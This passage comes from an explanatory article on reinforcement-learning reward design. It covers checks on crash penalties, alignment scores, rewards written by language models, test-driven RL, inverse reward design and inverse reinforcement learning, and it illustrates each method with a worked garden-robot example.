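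The two remaining rewards failed a stricter check, which asks how often a car could crash before the reward would rather leave it parked. An example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows how this works. A successful drive is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

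10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. A penalty of 50 may look severe next to a reward of 10, but this reward approves of a car that crashes on almost one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The rest were for research in 2021 or earlier, and the figures don't describe the cars that companies put on public roads.

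A designer could defend a low crash penalty because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest setting the real penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it to the real value as the driving improves. This keeps the goal separate from the hints that help the agent learn, which Booth and colleagues also recommend. But of eight driving papers that used hints, none described which part of the reward was the goal and which part was a hint.

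The garden reward fails a check of this kind too. It consists only of penalties, so a robot that is free to stay in the shed does best by staying there and scoring 0. The owner has to add a reward for reaching the gate. If it is above 45, the robot will go out even on a wet day, when the penalty for taking the pebble path is 45. If it is above 222, the robot will set out across dry grass even when it is certain to fall once, since the penalties are then 20 for time, 2 for lawn damage and 200 for the fall. Any value between 45 and 222 passes both checks.

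A few minutes of arithmetic can therefore catch gross errors before anyone trains a robot. But the checks only work on comparisons that someone thinks to make. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists weather among the conditions that driving depends on, and a designer who compares only drives in sunshine won't notice that a reward ignores rain.

### Scores and questions that help designers

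Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned the comparison of drives into a score. A person says which of two behaviours is better, for many pairs, and software checks whether the reward gives the better one a higher total. Without ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. It is the same measure as Kendall's tau, and it doesn't require anyone to know the intended reward.

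In the driving example, they add a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a successful drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The reward gives the gamble an average of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward agrees with the person on the other five of the six pairs, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score counts every disagreement equally, even one about a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so a designer who saw only the score could easily think the reward was nearly right.

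Suppose the garden's owner makes one comparison for a dry day and one for a wet day. Any fixed ratio other than 1.5 gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 0. Further tuning can't raise the score, which suggests that the reward lacks a feature. If both comparisons are for dry days, a ratio of 1.2 scores a perfect 1.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they had only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 example behaviours, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. When they also had the score, this rose to 93 per cent, and they reported a lower mental workload. The ranking came from the task's own success measure instead of an expert, so the study didn't test what happens when an expert's preferences are incomplete or inconsistent.

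Setting weights from scratch is harder than choosing between two rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

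Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the groups are tiny. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as expected if one of the five participants had succeeded almost completely and the other four had failed. The score's benefit is interesting because the other five could have worked the score out from the totals on their screens.

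Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a version of the score that a computer can maximise directly. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two totals and compresses it to between −1 and 1, which limits how much any one pair can contribute. The usual method of learning from comparisons has no such limit, so a mistaken answer can change the reward a lot. In Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks, the new method performed as well as or better than the usual one. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it reproduced different driving styles more distinctly.

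All of this assumes the features have already been chosen. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with a plain-language description of the task. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid tolls" becomes "keep the cost down." In the garden, "stay off wet grass" would become "avoid falls" and "protect the lawn." The designer then finds something measurable for each of these basic objectives.

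An algorithm then picks the easiest set of measurements that accounts for all of them. It may replace an outcome with its causes, as long as it includes every cause. In the garden example, lawn damage is hard to measure, so the algorithm might replace it with soil moisture and metres walked on grass. The designer would then again have to add the interaction feature, grass times wetness, by hand.

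Finally, the software has the designer choose between invented outcomes, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining weights. Suppose the garden owner's true penalty for a fall is 200 units and the software starts with a range from 0 to 1,000. The designer says whether a fall is worse than 500 units of extra walking, then 250, then 125. These three answers narrow the range to between 125 and 250. Every value in that range gives the right route in both kinds of weather, provided the other figures are correct.

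The software saves time by never asking a question whose answer it could already work out, so the answers can't contradict one another. A careless answer therefore rules out the correct weights for good, and nothing later in the process will reveal the mistake. Asking a few redundant questions would be slower but probably safer.

### Language models that write the reward

A language model can take over the trial and error itself. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards as computer code. It works in a loop:

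1. GPT-4 receives the code of the simulated environment, without its reward, and a short description of the task.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
4. A success measure written by people scores the policies, for example by how fast the robot runs.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward, together with a summary of how each of its terms and the success score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

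After five rounds, Eureka keeps the best reward it has found. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

This was a striking result in 2023, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4. But the comparison was uneven, because each run of Eureka tried 80 rewards and kept the one that did best on the success measure, while the human experts had one reward per task. Booth and colleagues' findings also suggest that a reward selected this way may work better with the algorithm used in the search than with others.

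DrEureka, a 2024 successor, trained policies for real robots. GPT-4 again wrote the rewards, this time with instructions to keep the movements safe. The software then tested the policy under different simulated conditions, such as higher or lower friction, to find the ranges in which it still worked. GPT-4 used those ranges to set how much the conditions varied in a final round of training. A real four-legged robot walked 34 per cent faster and 20 per cent further with this policy than with one trained using a human-designed reward and human-designed variations.

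Varying the friction should help the garden robot stay upright on wet grass, but it won't protect the lawn unless the success measure counts damage to it. If the simulator doesn't model turf, GPT-4 can't learn from the scores that something is missing. Eureka's results show how well a model can write a reward for a success measure that people have already chosen, but they aren't evidence that the measure captured what anyone wanted.

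In one of Eureka's experiments, a simulated humanoid learned to run with a reward selected for speed. In another version, a person watched the results and described in words what to improve. The second runner was slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses judgements of this kind to design rewards over repeated rounds. A language model writes a batch of rewards, and software discards those with low alignment scores on the comparisons collected so far. The system then trains agents on the rest. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, judges which agent in each pair drove better, and the system ranks the agents by the results. A person then comments on the best one, and the next round begins.

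This removes the need for a success formula, but the vision-language model does most of the judging. Its answers are also added to the comparisons used to filter the next batch of rewards. If it misses something in the videos, such as damage that shows only weeks later, the filter will tend to miss it too. The person sees only the winner of each round and may never learn what the losing agents did better.

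A more modest use of these models, described earlier, is to have them write only potential-based hints, which leaves the goal itself to people.

### Several tests instead of one reward

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2026), Yu, Wu and Ke replace the hand-written reward with tests that the designer writes, as programmers do for software. Pass-fail tests define the goal. For a simulated two-legged runner, the torso must stay upright and above a certain height at every step, and the average speed must reach 8 metres per second. Other tests only measure progress, for example by counting the steps on which the torso was high enough.

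The system compares pairs of runs by a fixed procedure. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, they count as equally good. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins. If both pass the same number, the system checks the hardest test first, meaning the one that past runs have passed least often, and prefers the run that passes it. If the runs are still tied, it compares their progress measurements, starting with those that have improved least. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score whole runs, and a second network divides each score into rewards for single steps.

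Judging whole runs should help with the mistake that most of Booth and colleagues' experts made, because the designer no longer gives a number to each situation. Yu and colleagues didn't test this with designers, but they did compare the trained runners. The figures below, from the extended version of the paper, set the standard hand-written reward for the task against one version of their method:

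| Measure | Target | Hand-written reward | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprightness (1 is vertical) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Speed (m/s) | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 |

The hand-written reward produced a runner that was more upright than necessary but too low. The tests produced one that met both posture targets at almost the same speed, though neither runner reached 8 metres per second.

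The thresholds now affect the trade-offs, although Yu and colleagues say that the method settles these automatically and that designers no longer have to set weights. When Yu and colleagues raised the required uprightness from 0.9 to 0.99, which cuts the permitted lean from about 26 degrees to 8, the runner's speed fell by about a quarter, from 7.34 to 5.55 metres per second. A designer who picks 0.99 because it sounds strict may not realise how much speed this gives up.

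The order of comparison also matters. Passing two easy tests beats passing one hard test, so a designer who splits one requirement into two gives it more influence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to rank the number of tests passed above their difficulty and that other tasks may need a different order.

In the garden, the owner might write three tests: no falls, no more than 5 units of lawn damage, and a time limit. The grass path takes 20 units of time and the pebble path 36. Wet grass suffers 12 units of damage and dry grass only 2. On a typical trip without a fall, the results depend on the time limit:

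| Time limit | Dry day | Wet day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | grass passes 3, pebbles 2 | grass passes 2, pebbles 2 |
| 40 | grass passes 3, pebbles 3 | grass passes 2, pebbles 3 |

With a limit of 25, the robot correctly takes the grass on dry days, but its choice on wet days depends on whether past trips have failed the time test or the lawn test more often. With a limit of 40, it correctly takes the pebbles in the rain but has no reason to prefer the grass when it is dry. No single limit lets the number of tests passed determine the right route in both weathers, just as no single ratio of terrain penalties worked in both. The owner could set a limit of 25 for dry days and 40 for wet ones, and would then be deciding how much extra time saving the lawn is worth.

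## Experiments that treat the written reward as evidence

A robot normally takes its owner's reward numbers literally. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, the robot treats them as evidence of what the owner wants. It works out which intended rewards would have made the written one a good choice in the situations the owner had in mind. If an owner tuned the garden robot only on dry days, the numbers are good evidence about dry grass but no evidence about wet grass, although a planner that took them literally would apply them there too.

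### Working backwards from the numbers

The method needs a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers usually write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, but sometimes make mistakes:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

- w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, and w* is the list that captures the intended reward.
- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the situations the designer had in mind.
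- ξ is a path the robot might take in M̃ if it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the features of that path.
- w* · φ(ξ) is the intended reward of the path, and E is the average over the paths the robot might take.
- β is the designer's reliability. At 0 the designer picks weights at random, and at high values the designer almost always picks weights that lead to the best behaviour.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, the robot must divide by a normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all the rewards the designer could have written add up to 1. It then multiplies the result by the prior, how likely it considered each intended reward beforehand.

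Suppose the owner's dry-day reward sends the garden robot across the grass, and that half of all the rewards the owner could have written would do the same. The last two columns show how likely the owner is to write a reward that leads to the grass, for three possible intended rewards:

| Intended penalty per metre (grass, pebbles) | Cost of grass path | Cost of pebble path | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
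| 1.3, 1.4 | 26 | 42 | 0.83 | almost 1 |
| 2.6, 1.5 | 52 | 45 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

If the robot first considered the penalties in the top two rows equally likely, it now gives the top row a probability of 71 per cent when β is 0.1 and 99.9 per cent when β is 1. Unlike with Shi and Knox's questions, the probability of an unlikely reward can rise again if later evidence supports it.

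The bottom row shows why the robot has to divide by the total. Its penalties favour the pebbles, but they are so small that even the grass path loses only 10 points. Without the division, a robot with β at 1 would consider these penalties almost nine million times as likely as those in the top row, only because they give every path a high score.

### Two approximations and a cautious planner

With two routes, the total is easy to compute. In most problems it has a term for every reward the designer could have written, and there may be infinitely many. To calculate one term, the robot has to solve a planning problem, because the term depends on how the robot would have behaved under that reward. The robot also needs a separate total for each reward the designer might have intended.

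Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of rewards the designer could have written, plans a path for each, and sums over only those samples. The other sums over possible paths instead of possible rewards, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour. The robot plans a path with the written reward in the training environment, computes the path's features, and treats them as if the designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times. Greater trust in the designer means a higher β, and so more demonstrations.

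Either way, the robot ends up with many possible intended rewards and has to choose one path. If it maximises the average reward, it ignores how uncertain it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it draw a sample of possible rewards and take the path whose worst-case total is best. The robot can look for the worst reward for the whole path or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and worked better in their tests. They think this is because a small sample is likely to include a bad weight for each type of ground, but unlikely to include one reward that is bad for all of them.

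### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, which the written reward didn't mention. There were four conditions:

- Forgotten terrain: the robot has a feature for lava, but the training map has none, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there.
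- Disagreeing sensors: two sensors agree about the terrain throughout training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like a target to the other.
- Raw measurements: the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell and no label. Software fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar ground, aiming at 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- Classifier: software labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the robot gets the same three values according to the label.

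The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, which the paper plots without giving exact figures. When the robot had a lava feature, inverse reward design made it avoid lava that it entered when it took the reward literally. When the sensors disagreed, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The results with raw measurements were similar, which is more impressive because nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. Every method did much worse with the classifier. A map has many lava cells, so the classifier was fairly likely to mislabel at least one as a target.

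These experiments test the inference rather than how real designers write rewards. In the first two conditions, the software picked the written reward at random, and in the other two the researchers fixed its values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that studies with people are still needed, and that real designers may make systematic mistakes that their model of independent errors doesn't capture. They add that planning is a bottleneck in larger problems, and that the robot can infer the intended reward only if its list of possible rewards contains it or a close approximation. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid beneficial things, such as a pot of gold, along with dangers such as lava.

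The method also assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the garden's owner wants the robot on the pebbles, thinks that path is 25 metres long, and sets the grass penalty at 1.3 times the pebble penalty, which would be enough at that length. The pebble path is really 30 metres long, so the grass route has the smaller total penalty, and a robot that assumes the owner knew the true length will conclude that the owner prefers the grass. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies such mismatches and proves that there may be no single reward that produces what the designer expects in both the designer's imagined world and the robot's model.

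### Caution on a wet day

Ratner and colleagues suggest that inverse reward design could make the car in their clear-weather example slow down in rain. The car can already drive more slowly, which is usually safer. The garden robot has no safer option like this, because the rain has wetted both paths.

Suppose the robot knows the dry-day penalties of 1.3 per metre for grass and 1.4 for pebbles, and has features for wet grass and wet pebbles. Every test day was dry, so no path in training had any wet metres, and the robot's beliefs about the weights of the wet features stay the same as in its prior. Suppose this prior gives equal probability to rain adding 0, 1 or 3 per metre to each surface. In the worst case, the total penalty is 20 × 4.3 = 86 for the grass path and 30 × 4.4 = 132 for the pebble path. The cautious robot therefore crosses the wet grass, where the true penalty is 52, instead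 of taking the pebble path, where it is 45.

The pebble path is longer, so an unknown extra cost per metre adds up to more on it. A robot that used average costs would also take the grass, at about 53 against 82. Caution worked in Lavaland because the robot could go round the lava on ground it knew. It would work here too if the pebble path had a roof:

| Situation | Worst case for grass | Worst case for pebbles | Cautious route |
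| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain adds 0, 1 or 3 on both | 86 | 132 | grass |
| A roof keeps the pebbles dry | 86 | 42 | pebbles |
| Rain adds at most 1 on pebbles | 86 | 72 | pebbles |

In the bottom row, the owner tells the robot in advance that rain makes little difference to pebbles. This information is enough to correct the route, but it is also most of what the robot was supposed to learn.

The robot's choice also depends on the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a worst case is meaningful only in comparison with something, and that shifting the zero point can change a cautious robot's choice even though it never changes the best path for a known reward. If the garden robot measures rewards relative to the wet pebble path, the pebbles always score 0 and the grass could be as much as 44 units worse, so the robot takes the pebbles. If it measures them relative to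 the wet grass path, the pebbles could be 106 units worse, so it takes the grass.

Staying in the shed is another possible reference point. If reaching the gate is worth 60, even the grass has a worst-case total of −26, so the robot stays in the shed. If it is worth 100, the robot crosses the wet grass. In the Lavaland tests, the best reference was the average of the features the robot would have met in training, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. In the garden, the robot still chooses the grass with this reference.

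### Asking the designer chosen questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot's uncertainty would be most useful for deciding what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea with software that shows the designer a few possible rewards, asks which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and updates its estimate of the intended reward after each answer.

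A designer who is free to write any reward reveals only which behaviour is best. Suppose the garden also has a route through a flower bed. The robot can't tell from a dry-day reward that leads to the grass whether to take the pebbles or the flower bed if someone closes the lawn. But if the robot offers the owner two rewards, one leading to the pebbles and the other to the flower bed, the owner's choice shows which of those routes they prefer.

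The software picks the question whose answer should give the most information about the intended reward. An answer that is hard to predict isn't always informative, because the designer may have no clear preference. Some questions offer a short list of complete rewards, while others fix most of the weights and let the designer set one, two or three with sliders.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer in two tasks, choosing flights and walking around a grid with 20 attractive or unpleasant objects. After as few as five questions, short lists of randomly chosen rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Long lists gave more information on the first question, but short ones gave more once the best behaviour was clear. Choosing the questions carefully improved the results further.

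A reward can include interactions between features, such as grass times wetness. The software could learn an intended reward with hundreds of interactions by asking only about simple weighted sums, as long as its list of possible intended rewards included interactions. When the list wrongly left them out, the software became confident but still did badly in new environments. A garden robot that assumes wetness can't change the penalty for grass could likewise become very confident in a terrain trade-off that is right on only some days.

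Choosing the questions still doesn't solve the problem of the dry training days. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in training. Liampas (2023) addresses this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* by continuing to ask questions after deployment. The robot groups the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, the software chooses one question at a time, the designer answers it separately for every environment, and the updated beliefs carry over to the next batch.

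In a 12 × 12 grid with simulated answers, the single-environment method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it exactly:

| Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |

The designer gives one answer per environment, so the 10 answers in the bottom row came from asking a single question in ten environments. This was more useful than asking many questions in one environment.

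Liampas also ran a test that resembles the arrival of rain, in which some features stayed at zero until later batches of environments. The robot still reached the best behaviour after about 40 answers. While learning, it used a cautious planner, and the version that worked best subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. In the garden, that planner would calculate about 84 for the wet grass and 129 for the wet pebbles, so it would make the same mistake as the worst-case planner until the owner answered a question about a wet day. Some of the cautious robots in the grid stayed near their starting point and ignored the goal, a fault that Liampas calls "blindness to success".

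### Proposing environments that might expose a mistake

A designer can correct a reward before the robot meets new conditions such as wet weather. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where a revised reward would give it the most information about what the designer wants. The designer checks the robot's behaviour there and corrects the reward, and then the search starts again.

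In the garden, asking about another dry day would waste the owner's time, because the robot can already tell which route is better. On a wet day, the pebbles are better in three of the nine combinations of extra costs in the prior, so asking about one would supply about 0.92 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a question with two possible answers. If the owner says that the robot should take the pebbles, only three combinations remain: an extra 1 on grass and 0 on pebbles, 3 and 0, or 3 and 1. The worst cases are then 86 for the grass and 72 for the pebbles, so one reliable answer is enough for the cautious robot to take the right route.

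He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward of six weighted features. They compared it with choosing test environments at random and with choosing them by difficulty, measured by how close the other cars and the traffic cones were. With simulated designers, the environments the method proposed led to better rewards than either alternative. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash even though the road would have looked easy by the difficulty measure.

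He and Dragan then had 14 robotics experts from their university write rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody could know the experts' intended rewards, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as no collisions and no driving off the road. Rewards written with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations. The experts also rated the robot's behaviour in each environment, and some of the cases they considered worst broke none of the rules. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, would have missed all the cases that broke no rules.

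The study is small, but it shows that the approach helps experts write rewards for their own goals. Designers who discover a missing feature can also add it without losing their earlier work, because the software uses all the earlier rewards to recalculate its estimate of the intended reward with the new feature included.

The search is limited to environments that the simulator can produce. An owner who forgot about rain when writing the reward may also forget it when modelling the garden in the simulator. That is less likely if someone else built the simulator and included weather settings, or if the environments come from a year of recordings. He and Dragan note that realistic collections of environments are hard to obtain. The search is also slow because it has to solve a planning problem for every combination of possible reward and candidate environment.

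### A separate reward for each environment

After several rounds, the designer may have to find one reward that works in many environments. Ratner and colleagues avoid this by asking for a separate reward for each environment. The robot applies the designer model from inverse reward design to each written reward in its own environment and multiplies the probabilities. A candidate for the intended reward is therefore likely if it gives a high score to the behavior that each written reward produces in its environment. The robot then plans with the average of the likely rewards.

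They tested this in two studies with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five small grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each participant tried to reproduce a path they were shown, once by setting a separate reward for each environment and once by setting a single reward for all of them.

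Averaged over the two studies, people who wrote separate rewards:

- took 51.4 per cent less time,
- rated the work 84.6 per cent higher for speed and ease,
- produced rewards with 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments, where regret is the intended reward the robot loses by not taking the best path.

Part of this advantage could have come from the inference instead of the separate rewards, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. In the grid worlds, this improved the single rewards, but the separate rewards still had clearly less regret. Practice doesn't explain the result either. In the grid study, people always wrote the separate rewards first, so practice should have helped them with the single reward. In the arm study, the order varied.

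Follow-up studies in grid worlds, each with 80 people, found smaller benefits, averaging 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. With five terrains in total, separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. They helped less with two terrains, because the trade-off is easy either way, and with all five, because each separate reward is then as hard to write as a single one. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

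Environments where only a few rewards produce the right path took people longer but led to less regret later. A reward that works there is more likely to be close to the intended one. The garden on a dry day is the opposite case, since any ratio below 1.5 works.

Suppose the owner correctly writes a ratio of 1.2 for a dry day and 2 for a wet day, and the only features are metres on grass and metres on pebbles. The inference uses only the routes these ratios lead to, and the two routes conflict. With the pebble penalty at 1 per metre and β at 1, a ratio of 1.5 makes the two routes together about 100 times as likely as a ratio of 1.2 or 1.8 does. The robot therefore settles near 1.5, where both routes have the same total penalty, so it has no real preference between them in either weather.

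Adding features for wet grass and wet pebbles removes this conflict. The wet-day reward then leaves the same three combinations of extra costs that the owner's answer left above, so the robot takes the right route in both kinds of weather.

### Larger tasks and newer kinds of evidence

Most of these experiments used small grids or a handful of weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply a related idea to bigger simulations: controlling cars on a highway, setting pandemic lockdown rules and giving insulin to a diabetes patient. Unlike inverse reward design, their method doesn't assume that the written reward works well in training, and the written rewards in their tests fail badly from the start.

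The method keeps the written reward and adds a correction, which a neural network learns from comparisons. An algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system. If the written reward ranks the two behaviours as the person does, the method tries to leave it unchanged. If not, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one, because most faulty written rewards are too high for some behaviour.

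In the garden, the reference could be an old planner that always takes the pebbles. On a dry day, the owner prefers the grass and the grass route scores higher under the written reward, so nothing changes. On a wet day, the owner prefers the pebbles but the grass route still scores higher, so the method lowers the reward for wet grass. A correction of more than 0.8 per metre switches the route. The network has to receive wetness as an input, or the correction will also apply on dry days.

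In all three simulations and a small grid world, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed far fewer comparisons. It did so even with a randomly initialised reference policy. This is good evidence that a flawed written reward is worth keeping. However, the comparisons came from software that knew the intended reward. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward also eventually made the results worse.

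*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several sets of reward weights that a person might have, finds the best path for each, and asks the person to compare the two paths that would reveal most about their weights. It also changes the environment to make the question more informative, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel for a delivery robot. It learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and people in a user study reported a lower mental workload. The delivery task varies only the type of ground, but another task, a simulated lunar landing, varies the wind. The system could therefore vary rain in a simulator that models it.

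A person can also change the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Because only the scene changes, the robot can identify which object mattered. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop needed avoiding. No model could learn this from corrections to the robot's movement, but one learned it when the person moved the laptop instead.

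Ngui and colleagues also taught their system to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one, a rule with the same form as the garden's. An earlier method, which had no information about the cup, learned the same behaviour for both. Two of the new models made almost no error with the closed cup. The researchers supplied the examples themselves and told the models whether the cup was open, so the test shows that the models can learn a conditional preference when given the condition, but not that they can discover the condition themselves.

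*GIFT* (2026) aims to base the learned reward on the person's broader intention rather than on patterns in the training data. With the information that its owner wants to protect the lawn and that wet lawns tear easily, a robot could penalise wet grass before its first test in wet conditions.

A robot can also say what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start with demonstrations instead of a written reward and look for features that vary a lot between them. Large variation means the person either doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

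Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug past a laptop and a person. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by a small but consistent amount, 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot perform the task. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, so this part of the study didn't test whether the robot could find the feature itself.

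In the garden, a test that looks for large variation probably wouldn't pick out wetness, because wetness is zero in every demonstration on a dry day.

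## Field trials of robots that learn terrain costs from people

A robot's owner may not be able to say how much worse a metre of wet grass is than a metre of pebbles, but can usually point to the route they would take. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from such choices instead of requiring someone to write one. It looks for a reward that makes the person's behaviour the best available, or close to it. Engineers have used this method to learn terrain costs for almost twenty years, and the newest systems also accept clicks, questionnaires and typed instructions.

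### What a walk across the lawn reveals

Suppose the owner steers the robot across the grass on a dry day. As before, this shows only that g is below 1.5p. If the owner also prefers 20 metres of grass to 22 metres of pebbles, g must be below 1.1p, and if they prefer 18 metres of pebbles to 20 metres of grass, g must be above 0.9p. A choice between two routes reveals more when the routes are closer to a tie. None of these choices provides evidence about wet grass.

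Even an unlimited number of dry-day choices would not determine the overall scale of the costs. Nor would they rule out costs of zero, which fit any behaviour because they make all routes tie for best. The choices also can't show whether the reward includes potential-based hints, because those hints leave the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who had worked on the 1999 proof about those hints, studied the problem in 2000. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists later results and notes that they all assume a person who discounts the future by the same factor at every step.

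*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers two agents who share a reward but face different dynamics or use different discount factors. Each agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. A hint depends on the expected score of the next state, and so on the dynamics. An addition to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged under one set of dynamics will therefore usually change it under another. If only adding a constant leaves both agents' behaviour unchanged, their behaviour determines the reward except for that constant.

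Rain changes the dynamics in the garden. Suppose the reward counts time, falls and lawn damage, with the figures used earlier, and the robot knows everything except the penalty F for a fall. On a dry day, the total penalty is 22 + 0.02F for the grass path and 36 + 0.03F for the pebble path. The grass is better for any F, so the robot can't learn anything about F from the owner's choice. On a wet day, the totals are 32 + 0.1F and 36 + 0.045F. An owner who now chooses the pebble path must have an F above about 73.

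This works because the owner minds a fall just as much whether or not it is raining. If the robot instead tries to learn a cost per metre of grass, rain changes that cost, so the theorem no longer applies.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an agent's behavior doesn't reveal rewards that depend only on things it can't influence, such as the weather. If an owner simply enjoys sunny days more, every route on a sunny day gets the same bonus, so the owner's choice of route can't reveal it. This doesn't matter for route planning, because the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

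### LittleDog and advice about single footsteps

Even an expert may be unable to demonstrate good behaviour for a legged robot from start to finish, because that would mean choosing every foothold. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007) faced this problem with LittleDog, a small four-legged robot that had to cross very uneven boards. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, they let the expert give advice at two levels.

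The expert first drew one path for the robot's body across a fairly easy board, then found 20 places where the robot had stepped badly and marked a better foothold for each. The software assumes that each marked foothold has at least as high a reward as any other the foot could have reached. It scores a body position by averaging over the footholds around it, so both kinds of advice constrain the same weights. Collecting the advice took about 10 minutes.

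| What the robot learned from | Easier board (seconds) | Harder board (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 | 45.7 |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| Nothing | 40.3 | fell |

The robot that learned only from the path fell even on the easier board, which the untrained robot could cross. Many different foothold costs can fit a single path, and the software probably learned bad ones. The team had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, but no version did significantly better than the one trained with 10 minutes of advice.

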